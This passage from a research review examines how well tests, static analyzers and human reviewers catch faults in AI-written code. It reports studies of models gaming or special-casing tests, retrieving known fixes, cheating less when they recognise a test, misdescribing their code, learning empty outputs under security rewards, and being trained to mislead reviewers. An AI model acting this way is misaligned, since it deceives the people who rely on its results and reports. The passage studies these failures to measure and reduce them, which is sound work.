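The results make it hard to accept the researchers' claim that the whole gap is reward hacking. An honest but weak programmer could build every feature separately, fail to combine them, and produce the same gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap reflects lack of ability. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible suite, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. If agents had neglected combinations only because no visible test rewarded them, the extra tests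 should have helped more consistently.

The gap is therefore a better measure of how far visible tests overstate a program's quality than of how often models game them. The overstatement matters most to a team deciding whether to accept the program. No people attempted the SpecBench tasks, so the results can't show whether a human programmer with the same visible tests would leave a smaller gap.

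### How many accepted fixes are wrong

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) re-examined code that had already passed the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They collected patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025, of which 11,041 had passed. SWE-bench takes its tests from the pull request in which a person fixed the problem. The person wrote them to check that fix, so they may not separate good fixes from bad ones in general.

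Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write extra tests, including tests for relevant code that the existing ones never ran. The model then wrote faulty fixes that still passed, and more tests to reject those fixes. In one task, an agent had to change how the web framework Django passes a password to a database program. The new route accepts only text, but the original tests didn't include a password stored as a number, so they passed 25 patches that would fail on one.

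The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the accepted patches, or 19.78%. The top agent, TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, went from solving 78.8% of tasks to 62.2%. Harder tasks evidently don't guarantee stronger tests, since scores on a sample of 150 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro fell by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than the 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

The 19.78% is the share of passing patches that are wrong, which differs from the miss rate, the share of wrong patches that pass. Thirty agents with 500 tasks each make 15,000 results. Of these, 3,959 failed the original tests and another 2,184 failed only the stronger ones. If all 6,143 were defective, the original tests missed 2,184 of them, a miss rate of about 36%. For TRAE alone, the same calculation gives 44%.

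Stronger tests can be wrong too. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the human fix that a good alternative might lack, and they corrected those tests before counting. Excluding those tasks instead still leaves 1,683 rejections, or 15% of the accepted patches. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from pull requests can also be too strict, so some of the 3,959 failures on the original tests may have been good fixes. The true miss rate would then be higher than 36%, because the original tests would have caught fewer defective patches.

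Gaming explains little of this directly, because SWE-bench hides the tests that decide whether a patch passes from the agents. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and found logic errors in 47, while another 35 fixed the main case but missed others. They link these errors to training that rewards models for passing tests. That is plausible, but they did not compare models trained in different ways, and weak tests combined with difficult problems could produce the same errors. They also did not compare models with people, since they kept only new tests that the human fix could pass.

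METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used human judgement instead of stronger tests. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the benchmark, and 47 human-written originals that the projects had already merged. The maintainers weren't told which were which, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones, so METR scaled the AI results to count 68% as a full score.

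Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 points below the benchmark score, and they would have rejected about half of the AI pull requests that passed the tests. The five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in the second half of 2025. METR warns that newer models may do better.

Maintainers rejected some pull requests because the fix didn't work or broke something else, but others because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, so the result doesn't mean that half of the code was defective. People had usually revised their fixes after feedback, while the agents had only one attempt, and maintainers may have recognised some of the human fixes. METR therefore cautions against using the figures to compare AI with people. The figures are better evidence that code that passes a project's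 tests often doesn't meet its maintainers' standards.

### Do newer models do this more or less?

A model can also get a correct answer by finding someone else's solution. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Naman Jain, reports an experiment at Cursor with models current in mid-2026. An AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. It found that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's stored history, instead of working it out.

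Jain then removed that history and blocked internet access, except for downloading packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by less than one percentage point. Jain ran the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

| Model, at the highest effort tested | Standard score | Score with history and web sealed | Difference in points |
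|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |

The difference grew with each Claude version but not between the two GPT models, so greater ability doesn't necessarily increase it. Opus 4.8 was still the best model after the change, but its lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0.

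Opus 4.8 also retrieved fixes more often than it needed to. If 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro were retrieved, it retrieved fixes for about 55% of all tasks. Its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer look them up, so it seems to have solved about three quarters of those tasks anyway. A retrieved fix is usually correct, and a programmer who finds one in everyday work has done nothing wrong. Retrieval mainly misleads people who use the score to predict how a model will do on new problems, which have no existing fix.

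Anthropic's models have come to game impossible coding problems less often, according to its system cards, the reports on testing and risks that a developer publishes with a model. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gamed 37.5% of such problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished tasks.

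Outside tests of Claude Fable 5.2 give a lower but less certain figure. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested the model in November on an unfinished benchmark that offers models tempting shortcuts. Fable 5.2 took them about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. On one task where Fable 5.2 cheated, peralice added a line to the prompt describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

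peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If it holds up, Fable 5.2's low average may partly reflect the model recognising that it is in a test. It also exploited weak scoring on an ordinary benchmark task that contained no deliberate trap, and in some runs it misdescribed what its code did. Anthropic's own tests point to the same difficulty. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes from the company's latest system card that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of behavioural audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The card gives little idea of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, cheema adds.

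OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives figures from September 2026 for a related behaviour, which is going beyond the permitted target when a task is difficult or impossible. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A model could stay within its permitted target and still write code that only satisfies the tests, so GPT-6 Astra's result is not direct evidence about test gaming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

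In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Cheating has probably become less common since 2025, so GPT-5's 76% would be a badly misleading estimate for a current model. How much cheating has fallen is much harder to judge, because the tests differ and at least one model seems to behave better when it knows it is being tested.

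### What has reduced it

Instructions can greatly change how often models pass tests without doing the task. In ImpossibleBench, the loosest prompt told a model to implement the description and pass all the tests. The strictest told it to look for flawed tests, stop if it found one, and not shape its code to pass them. A change of this kind cut GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting contest problems from 92% to 1%, with no statistically significant effect on the original problems. ImpossibleBench also tried giving models a way to stop and ask for a person.

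| Change | Model | Impossible tasks | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 (2025) | Contest problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 (2025) | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| Option to ask for a person | GPT-5 (2025) | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to ask for a person | o3 (2025) | SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |
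| Instruction against hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Anthropic's coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Instruction against hacking | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Anthropic's coding problems | 37.5% | 20.0% |

Instructions helped much less on SWE-bench than on contest problems, and real projects resemble SWE-bench more. The option to ask for a person worked better there for OpenAI's models, though it slightly lowered their performance on the original tasks, and it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. This option gives the author an alternative when false passes are most likely, which is when it can't do the task and could otherwise only keep trying. Pressure to keep trying seems to make things worse. Jain found that models tried to retrieve known fixes more often when prompted to keep working without stopping.

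Hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench brought successful cheating close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks, because models that aren't cheating use tests to find their mistakes. Letting models read the tests but not change them recovered most of that loss. Read-only access worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it doesn't stop a model from writing code that treats the test inputs as special cases.

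A team can combine these measures by giving the model visible tests that it can't change and holding back other tests that combine features in new ways. It should choose between versions of a program by something other than their scores on the visible tests. Otherwise, it may discard a half-working compiler for a fake one. Choosing by held-out scores would have kept the real compiler, but those scores also become less reliable if the team keeps using them to choose.

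## Does clearing an analyzer's warnings make AI-written code safer?

When a coding agent such as GitHub's revises its code until an analyzer's warnings are gone, it may have removed the faults or only the code that triggered the warnings. Researchers have to judge security with something other than that analyzer to tell which happened.

### From matching patterns to tracking data

The simplest analyzers match patterns. Bandit, which checks Python, breaks a program into a tree of its parts and runs security checks on the tree. Semgrep compares code with rules that look similar to the code. Either can warn that a program uses eval, a Python function that runs whatever text it receives as code.

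CodeQL also tracks data. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes how CodeQL turns source code into a database that includes graphs of how data moves, and then queries it for particular weaknesses. In taint analysis, the tool marks data from an untrusted source, follows it through the program, and warns if it reaches a dangerous operation. For the shop's file-path fault, the source is the invoice number and the dangerous operation is opening the file.

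The analyzer raises false alarms because it lacks context. Suppose the shop has its own function that rejects any invoice number containing non-digits. If the analyzer doesn't recognise that function as a safeguard, it will still report the file path. According to *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), CodeQL raises false alarms when it is overly cautious about risky patterns, and misses faults that depend on exact values, the route taken through the code, or runtime behaviour.

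*SPLASH* (2026) points out that analyzers are good at finding dangerous code, but that a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. The shop's missing ownership check is a fault of this type.

### How much analyzers miss in AI-written code

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two analyzers with human judgement on 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. Reviewers checked each program for the one weakness its task was designed to provoke, and found it in 39% of them. CodeQL caught 34% of the vulnerable programs, and 67% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. For Semgrep, these figures were 54% and 52%.

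Semgrep rated 60% of the programs secure, almost the same as the reviewers' 61%. The totals are close only because Semgrep's errors offset each other. It missed roughly 200 vulnerable programs and flagged roughly 200 secure ones, so comparing only the totals would greatly overstate its accuracy.

In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) got a similar result for CodeQL using a different method. On 119 tasks whose security tests run the code, CodeQL missed 66% of the insecure cases and flagged 18% of the secure ones.

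The most direct evidence on clearing warnings comes from *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the stronger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on three sets of Python tasks, and judged security separately from the analyzers, Semgrep and Bandit. The table covers programs that worked, before any feedback. It leaves out Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on BaxBench, where only 12 of its programs worked.

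| Tasks | Judge of security | Insecure share of working programs | Share of those that the analyzers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Security tests | 62.0–87.3% | 4.2–5.6% |
| BaxBench | Attacks on the running program | 41.0–61.2% | 32.4–41.5% |
| RiskyPy | A language model | 45.5–58.0% | 80.0–93.8% |

Lunghi and colleagues chose these sets to differ in this way. Many weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no pattern a rule could match, while RiskyPy contains only tasks on which an analyzer had flagged a model's solution. An analyzer's miss rate on ordinary work could lie anywhere between its rates on these sets.

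On RiskyPy, the analyzers flagged 94% of DeepSeek's insecure working programs but also about 86% of its secure ones, so the high figures don't show that the warnings were informative.

### Warning-free programs and secure programs

Lunghi and colleagues tried several ways of giving a model the warnings. In Steering, Semgrep runs after each new line. If it raises a warning, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning and a suggested fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. Comment puts the warning in a code comment instead. FDSP, an existing method, starts from a complete program and has the model propose repairs until the analyzer reports no warnings. The study ran FDSP once with Bandit and once with Semgrep.

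The next table shows the RiskyPy results in percentage points. Each cell gives the change in the share of tasks with a working, warning-free program, then the change in the share with a working, secure program.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +21.9 / −2.7 | +47.0 / +11.9 | +25.1 / −4.1 |
| Comment | +24.7 / 0.0 | +12.3 / −6.8 | +28.8 / +0.5 |
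| FDSP with Bandit | +27.4 / −4.1 | +43.8 / +13.7 | +27.9 / −4.1 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8 / −4.1 | +48.4 / +9.1 | +29.7 / −4.6 |

All 12 gains in warning-free programs are statistically significant, but only two of the security gains are: Steering and FDSP with Bandit, both on DeepSeek. The 12 exclude PromSec, which uses Bandit to score rewritten programs but never shows the model Bandit's warnings. PromSec lowered both measures for all three models.

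Seven of the ten security changes that weren't significant gains were losses, so a lack of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Another cause is that between 39% and 52% of the working programs the analyzers flagged were already secure, so clearing their warnings could not make them safer. Some of the edits also stopped programs from working.

With FDSP and Semgrep, every working program from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B was free of warnings after the feedback, so the results for the 73 tasks can be converted into a full count.

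| Working programs | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Secure, no warning | 7 | 20 |
| Secure, with a warning | 16 | 0 |
| Insecure, with a warning | 24 | 0 |
| Insecure, no warning | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 53 | 34 |

With the feedback, the number of insecure programs that passed the analyzers more than doubled, from six of 30 to all 14. The analyzers' miss rate therefore rose from 20% to 100%, though that rise alone would do no harm. A team that accepts only warning-free programs would get 13 more secure programs and eight more insecure ones. A team that had been accepting every working program would get three fewer secure programs and 16 fewer insecure ones. Whether the feedback helped therefore depends partly on how the team handled warnings before.

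These security verdicts come from a language model, and people often disagree about which programs are secure. Two experienced engineers labelled the same 50 programs and agreed on 33, or 66% (Cohen's kappa was 0.361, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). One called 30 programs secure and the other 17. The model's verdicts matched one engineer's 74% of the time and the other's 72%, so they fall within the range of human opinion, but the share of programs that count as secure depends heavily on how strict the judge is.

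The comparison before and after feedback is sturdier, because the same judge scored both. If a judge wrongly rejects a share a of secure programs and wrongly accepts a share b of insecure ones, both before and after, then

measured change = (1 − a − b) × true change.

If a and b are both 0.15, a true gain of 20 points appears as 14. Such errors could hide a small gain, but they would be unlikely to turn gains as large as those in warning-free programs into the losses in the table.

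### Solved, silenced and broke

Lunghi and colleagues also recorded what happened after each type of warning that interrupted Steering. "Solved" means the warning went away and an insecure program became secure and still worked. "Broke" means a working program stopped working. "Silenced" means the warning went away and the program worked but was still insecure. "Did nothing" means the warning remained or the program had been secure all along.

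| Model | Cases | Solved | Silenced | Broke | Did nothing | Already broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 106 | 0.9% | 8.5% | 22.6% | 56.6% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 354 | 18.1% | 7.9% | 9.0% | 62.1% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 320 | 4.7% | 6.2% | 15.9% | 63.8% | 9.4% |

The paper warns that a "silenced" case isn't necessarily one in which the model hid the vulnerability. The verdict applies to the whole program, so a case still counts as silenced if the model fixes the fault behind the warning but the program has an unrelated weakness. The flagged fault therefore survived without its warning in at most 6–9% of cases, and nothing in the data shows that the models intended to hide it. For the two Qwen models, broken programs were a bigger problem than silenced warnings.

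### When the warning is wrong

Programmers tend to ignore false alarms, which at least leaves their code intact, but models are more likely to act on them. BaxBench's tests connect to each web application from outside its container, the isolated environment it runs in, so the application must accept outside connections. Semgrep warns against the setting that allows this. Steering told the models to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task, but they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases.

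With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and resisted attack fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. The share that attacks succeeded against also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, but an application that nobody can reach is hard to attack. Semgrep flagged far fewer applications, almost entirely because the flagged ones had stopped working.

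The outcome labels understate this damage. Only 38 cases involving this warning count as "broke", probably because a program that was already secure counts as "did nothing" even if the feedback then breaks it.

Models don't act on every warning. Many RiskyPy tasks require a program that fetches a web address supplied by the user. Semgrep flags this behaviour, and DeepSeek kept it in 53.4% of cases. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out warnings that conflict with the task before they reach the model, and suggest letting the model justify keeping flagged code.

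### Where the feedback helped

Analyzer feedback helped DeepSeek, the strongest of the three models. With Steering, its share of working, secure programs on RiskyPy rose from 52.5% to 64.4%. It did well when the fix was local, such as replacing Python's standard parser for XML data with a safer one. Feedback about the parser solved 30 of 99 cases and broke two. DeepSeek also handled some larger repairs. Warnings about eval usually require rewriting the surrounding code, and DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 such cases and broke none. The same warning broke about a third of the Qwen models' programs.

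The reply is persuasive because a team would normally use its best available model, and current leading models are stronger than DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. However, DeepSeek might have made much of its gain without an analyzer. It reached 63.5% when it criticised and revised its own code, a method called Self-Refine. The analyzer's clearest advantage was that it required far fewer output tokens (the units of text a model produces) than Self-Refine. Compared with unaided generation, Steering used 1.7 times as many and Self-Refine used 18.3 times as many.

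Le and colleagues also found a modest benefit when they gave GPT-5.4-mini CodeQL's findings over five rounds of repair. The share of programs that CodeQL considered secure rose by 5.0 percentage points, and the share that passed hidden tests of both function and security rose by 6.7 points, or about eight of 119 tasks. CodeQL's results did not overstate the improvement here, but most of the insecure programs remained insecure.

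The paper's own system, FALCON, did much better, gaining 25.2 points on the hidden tests. It runs the program on hostile inputs, records what happens, and gives the model any violation as an example to fix. It can still miss a fault that none of its inputs triggers.

### Security as a training reward

Reinforcement learning can push a model much harder towards passing a check than a few rounds of repair can, because it scores thousands of the model's programs. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for not using analyzers as the reward in its system, SecCoderX. Analyzers cover a fixed set of weaknesses and languages, so they miss many faults. They are also slow, and many need code that compiles, whereas training tasks often ask for a single function.

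An analyzer's limited coverage affects whether its verdicts are right, but its slowness does not. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) dealt with the slowness by sending many programs at once to Amazon's analyzer CodeGuru, which allowed thousands to be checked in under a minute. However, with an all-or-nothing reward, the models learned to write no code, which always counted as secure. The researchers then gave the full reward only for answers that contained secure code, and 0.8 for refusals, because a model needs to refuse malicious requests.

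Wu and colleagues guarded against the same shortcut by penalising programs more than 30% shorter or 50% longer than the model's original answer. Their results show that a safety score alone can mislead. On one set of tasks, SecCoderX raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's safety rate from 61.5% to 69.4%, and an earlier training method, ProSec, raised it to 69.3%. On a measure that credits safe code only to the extent that it also works, SecCoderX raised the model's score from 32.0% to 37.3%, while ProSec lowered it to 16.1%. The comparison may be unfair to ProSec, because Wu and colleagues had to reproduce it with training data made for another model.

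Code can have no security findings and still not work. In *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026), StarCoder2-7B had the highest share of programs without security findings, 99.7%, but only 1.3% of its programs passed all their tests. DeepSeek-6.7B had the lowest share of the three models, 96.3%, and the highest pass rate, 14.3%. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) also found that some methods for securing code simply remove the vulnerable code.

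With PurpCode's fix for empty answers, security scores improved on one benchmark but not on another. During reinforcement learning, its 14-billion-parameter model rose from 54.7% to 98.4% on a benchmark scored by CodeQL. It stayed at 52.0% on the Python part of CWEval, which also tests whether the code works. A different analyzer supplied the training reward, so the model had learned something that satisfied more than one tool. The CWEval result is only weak evidence that this was not real security, because the reported scores are all consistent with a set of just 25 tasks.

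Le and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained two small Qwen models with a reward that gave equal weight to the share of functional tests passed and a security score. In one version the security score came from a static analyzer, and in another it came from FALCON. They then used tests not used in training to measure how often the code both worked and was secure.

| Security part of the reward | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
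|---|---|---|
| Static analyzer | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| A model trained to judge security | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |

The training reward kept rising in every version, but for the smaller model trained with the analyzer, the share of working, secure code eventually fell. The same happened with the trained judge, so replacing the analyzer with a model doesn't by itself solve the problem. Averaging those two scores didn't help either, but combining either one with FALCON raised the results to 52–57% for the smaller model and 71–77% for the larger. FALCON may also become less effective, because the training reused a fixed set of attacks, and Le and colleagues caution that a model could specialise in resisting those.

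## Are human reviewers persuaded by code that only looks right?

A human reviewer can ask what the program is for and so catch faults that tests and analyzers miss, such as the shop's missing ownership check. Reviewers also miss defects, and they might miss more of them in AI-written code. One possible reason is that training on people's approval teaches a model to write code that people wrongly approve. Fluent, tidy code may also look right even if training never rewarded persuasion, or reviewers may have too many changes to read. These problems need different remedies, since a better-trained model doesn't give reviewers more time, and persuasive code might fool a second reviewer as easily as the first.

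### What reviewers caught before AI

Before AI wrote much code, most of the problems reviewers corrected did not affect what the program did. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises the main studies. In 2009, Mäntylä and Lassenius reported that most defects found by company and student reviewers made code harder to understand or modify. In 2014, Beller and colleagues found that reviews in two open-source projects led to more changes in maintainability than in function.

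Reviewers don't necessarily miss most functional faults. Tests expose some wrong results before review, so the code that reaches reviewers may contain more confusing names and tangled loops than wrong results. Bavota and Russo (2015) cite research in which parts of a program with a higher share of reviewed changes needed fewer fixes after release. That is only a correlation, but it suggests that review did more than tidy the code.

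The finding makes comment counts hard to interpret. Suppose reviewers make eight comments per thousand lines of human code, six about readability and two about functional faults. A model's tidier code might draw only two comments about readability, while reviewers still find both functional faults. The count falls from eight to four, although review works as well as before. If the neat appearance also makes reviewers less careful and they find only one functional fault, the count falls to three. A team would struggle to tell three comments from four, but at three its reviewers are missing half the functional faults they used to catch.

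Comments on agents' pull requests seem to have a different mix of themes from comments on human-written ones. Farrag describes a study by Haider and Zimmermann in which functional correctness was the most common theme, ahead of restructuring, documentation and style. The agents' code may have been tidier, or wrong more often, or both. The study had no human-written code for comparison, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

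Reviewers also contribute knowledge that a change doesn't contain. Farrag examined 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named an existing part of the project that the pull request hadn't touched. That figure is probably an underestimate. In the shop's case, a reviewer might point out that a function elsewhere already checks who owns an invoice, which nobody could tell from the new code, however tidy it is.

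### Persuasion learned in training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model for human approval makes its wrong answers harder to spot, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. People can't rate every answer during training, so the reward usually comes from an automatic substitute for their ratings.

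For programming, Wen and colleagues based the stand-in on how people checked code. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. A larger set of about 34 tests per problem determined whether each program was correct.

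In a second task, a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The model's reward came from another model that imitated human judgements, either of similar arguments or of chatbot answers in general.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers that people accepted | People's overall error rate | Rise in approval |
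|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |
| Story questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Story questions, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Wen and colleagues measured the miss rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier or harder problems can't explain its rise. Laziness can't explain it either, at least for the programs, because the students spent slightly longer on those from the trained model.

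On the story questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote, while wrong programs written before the training typically failed the first one. The programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so the students had to rely even more on their tests.

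In the programming experiment, the model learned to pass easy tests. The students also checked its code with easy tests, so code that passed the first set tended to pass the second. The model never received the students' reactions, so the result is not mainly about persuasion. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, more answers were right and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

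Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the experiment's code, and their findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* cast doubt on how well its results apply to ordinary training. In the story task, the training had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model's input left out the story entirely. Under those conditions, a model can still learn to sound right even though it has little chance to learn to answer correctly.

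Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories in the version with general preferences. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near 50%. When they shortened the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the shortened stories were not the only cause of the original pattern.

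Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. They found that the training had cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The students still accepted more wrong programs, so the experiment shows that training a model can make reviewers miss more errors. Chandna and colleagues also consider the general risk plausible. But one experiment with a small, old model and a flawed set-up is weak evidence that current models have learned to persuade reviewers.

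### Tidy code and complicated code

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis gives a reason to expect polished code to mislead reviewers. People judge how well they understand something partly by how easy it feels to take in, so a reviewer may feel sure of a change because it reads smoothly. If this effect dominates, reviewers should miss more faults in code that looks simple.

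The experiments so far link missed faults to complicated code instead. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with 385 developers mentioned earlier. Complex code led people to accept more incorrect revisions, but the evidence did not support an effect of a human or AI label. The revisions were small edits that answer a reviewer's comment, which people can accept with one click on platforms such as GitHub. The researchers controlled for whether each revision was correct, so they could separate accepting a bad revision from rejecting a good one.

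There was also no evidence that the label changed the effect of complexity, although a small effect of the label could still exist. Wen and colleagues' results are consistent with the finding on complexity, since the programs that misled more students were also harder to read.

Neither experiment tests polish directly. Complex code can be neatly formatted and well explained, and Singh and colleagues' labels changed what developers believed about the author, not how the code was written. A direct test would put the same fault into tidy and untidy versions of equally complex code and count how often reviewers missed it. Without such a test, the claim that polish misleads reviewers rests mainly on practitioners' reports and psychological research on other tasks.

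Reviewers at work also don't seem to approve AI-written code just because it looks good. LeadDev describes a year-long study of 3.52 million changes at a large technology company, where AI-generated C++ changes drew 1.92 times as many review discussions that blocked approval. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, after adjusting for the author, the month and the size of the change. The extra objections could mean that the code had more faults or that reviewers were more suspicious of it. They are evidence against easy approval, but they don't show how many faults reviewers missed.

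### What happens to agents' pull requests

Much of the public evidence on how people handle agents' work comes from one dataset, described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). The dataset covers 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub up to August 2025, including 33,596 in projects with more than 100 stars.

In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) report that projects merged 71.5% of the 33,596 pull requests opened by AI coding agents. The rate ranged from 43% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. Codex opened almost two thirds of the pull requests, and without it the overall rate would be 51%. A study's overall merge rate can therefore depend heavily on which agents its sample contains.

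Ehsani and colleagues classified 562 rejected pull requests: 228 had received no meaningful human attention, 142 duplicated other work, and 99 had failed automated builds or tests. Only 19 were rejected for an incorrect implementation, so a rejection is usually weak evidence that a person found the code wrong. Reviewers who find a fault often ask for a repair instead of rejecting the change, so they catch more faults than this count includes.

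Studies of the same dataset can also seem to contradict each other about review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) gives results for all the popular projects and for the subset where the data also included human-written pull requests.

| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | A person took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents', all popular projects | 33,596 | 61.4% | 15.9% |
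| Agents', projects with both kinds of author | 9,616 | 28.9% | 30.1% |
| People's, same projects | 5,574 | 34.5% | 30.8% |

Most pull requests by agents in this dataset had no recorded review. But in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, those by agents were slightly more likely to have one. The first result comes mostly from the other projects, where 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. Comparing the first row with the third would therefore confuse a difference between projects with a difference between authors.

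Measured review rates also depend on what counts as a review. Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone read and approved it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* counts any formal review by a person other than the author, which helps explain why its rates are so much higher. Not every human comment evaluates the code. On agents' pull requests in the shared projects, 26% of people's comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human-written pull requests.

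Merging a change doesn't establish that it works. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) used a later version of the dataset to study 1,262 changes in which agents tried to make programs faster or less wasteful. In one, the agent Devin reported cutting a scheduling function's running time from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the new performance test, another approved the change, and it was merged 1.1 hours after it opened. The test could catch a return to 6 seconds, but nobody reported repeating Devin's measurement.

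Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged changes of this kind. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three fell short of the agent's claim, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed what the program did on inputs that its tests didn't cover. Whether projects accepted a change depended much more on their history with agents than on the evidence submitted with it. The acceptance rate rose from 31–37% to 70% with the agent's record in the project, while including tests or measurements made no detectable difference.

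Speed is hard to judge by reading code, so reviewers may do better with ordinary faults. Human-written changes were also not rerun for comparison. The sample does show that maintainers approve claims they could have checked, and any of the three explanations might account for this.

### Too many changes to read

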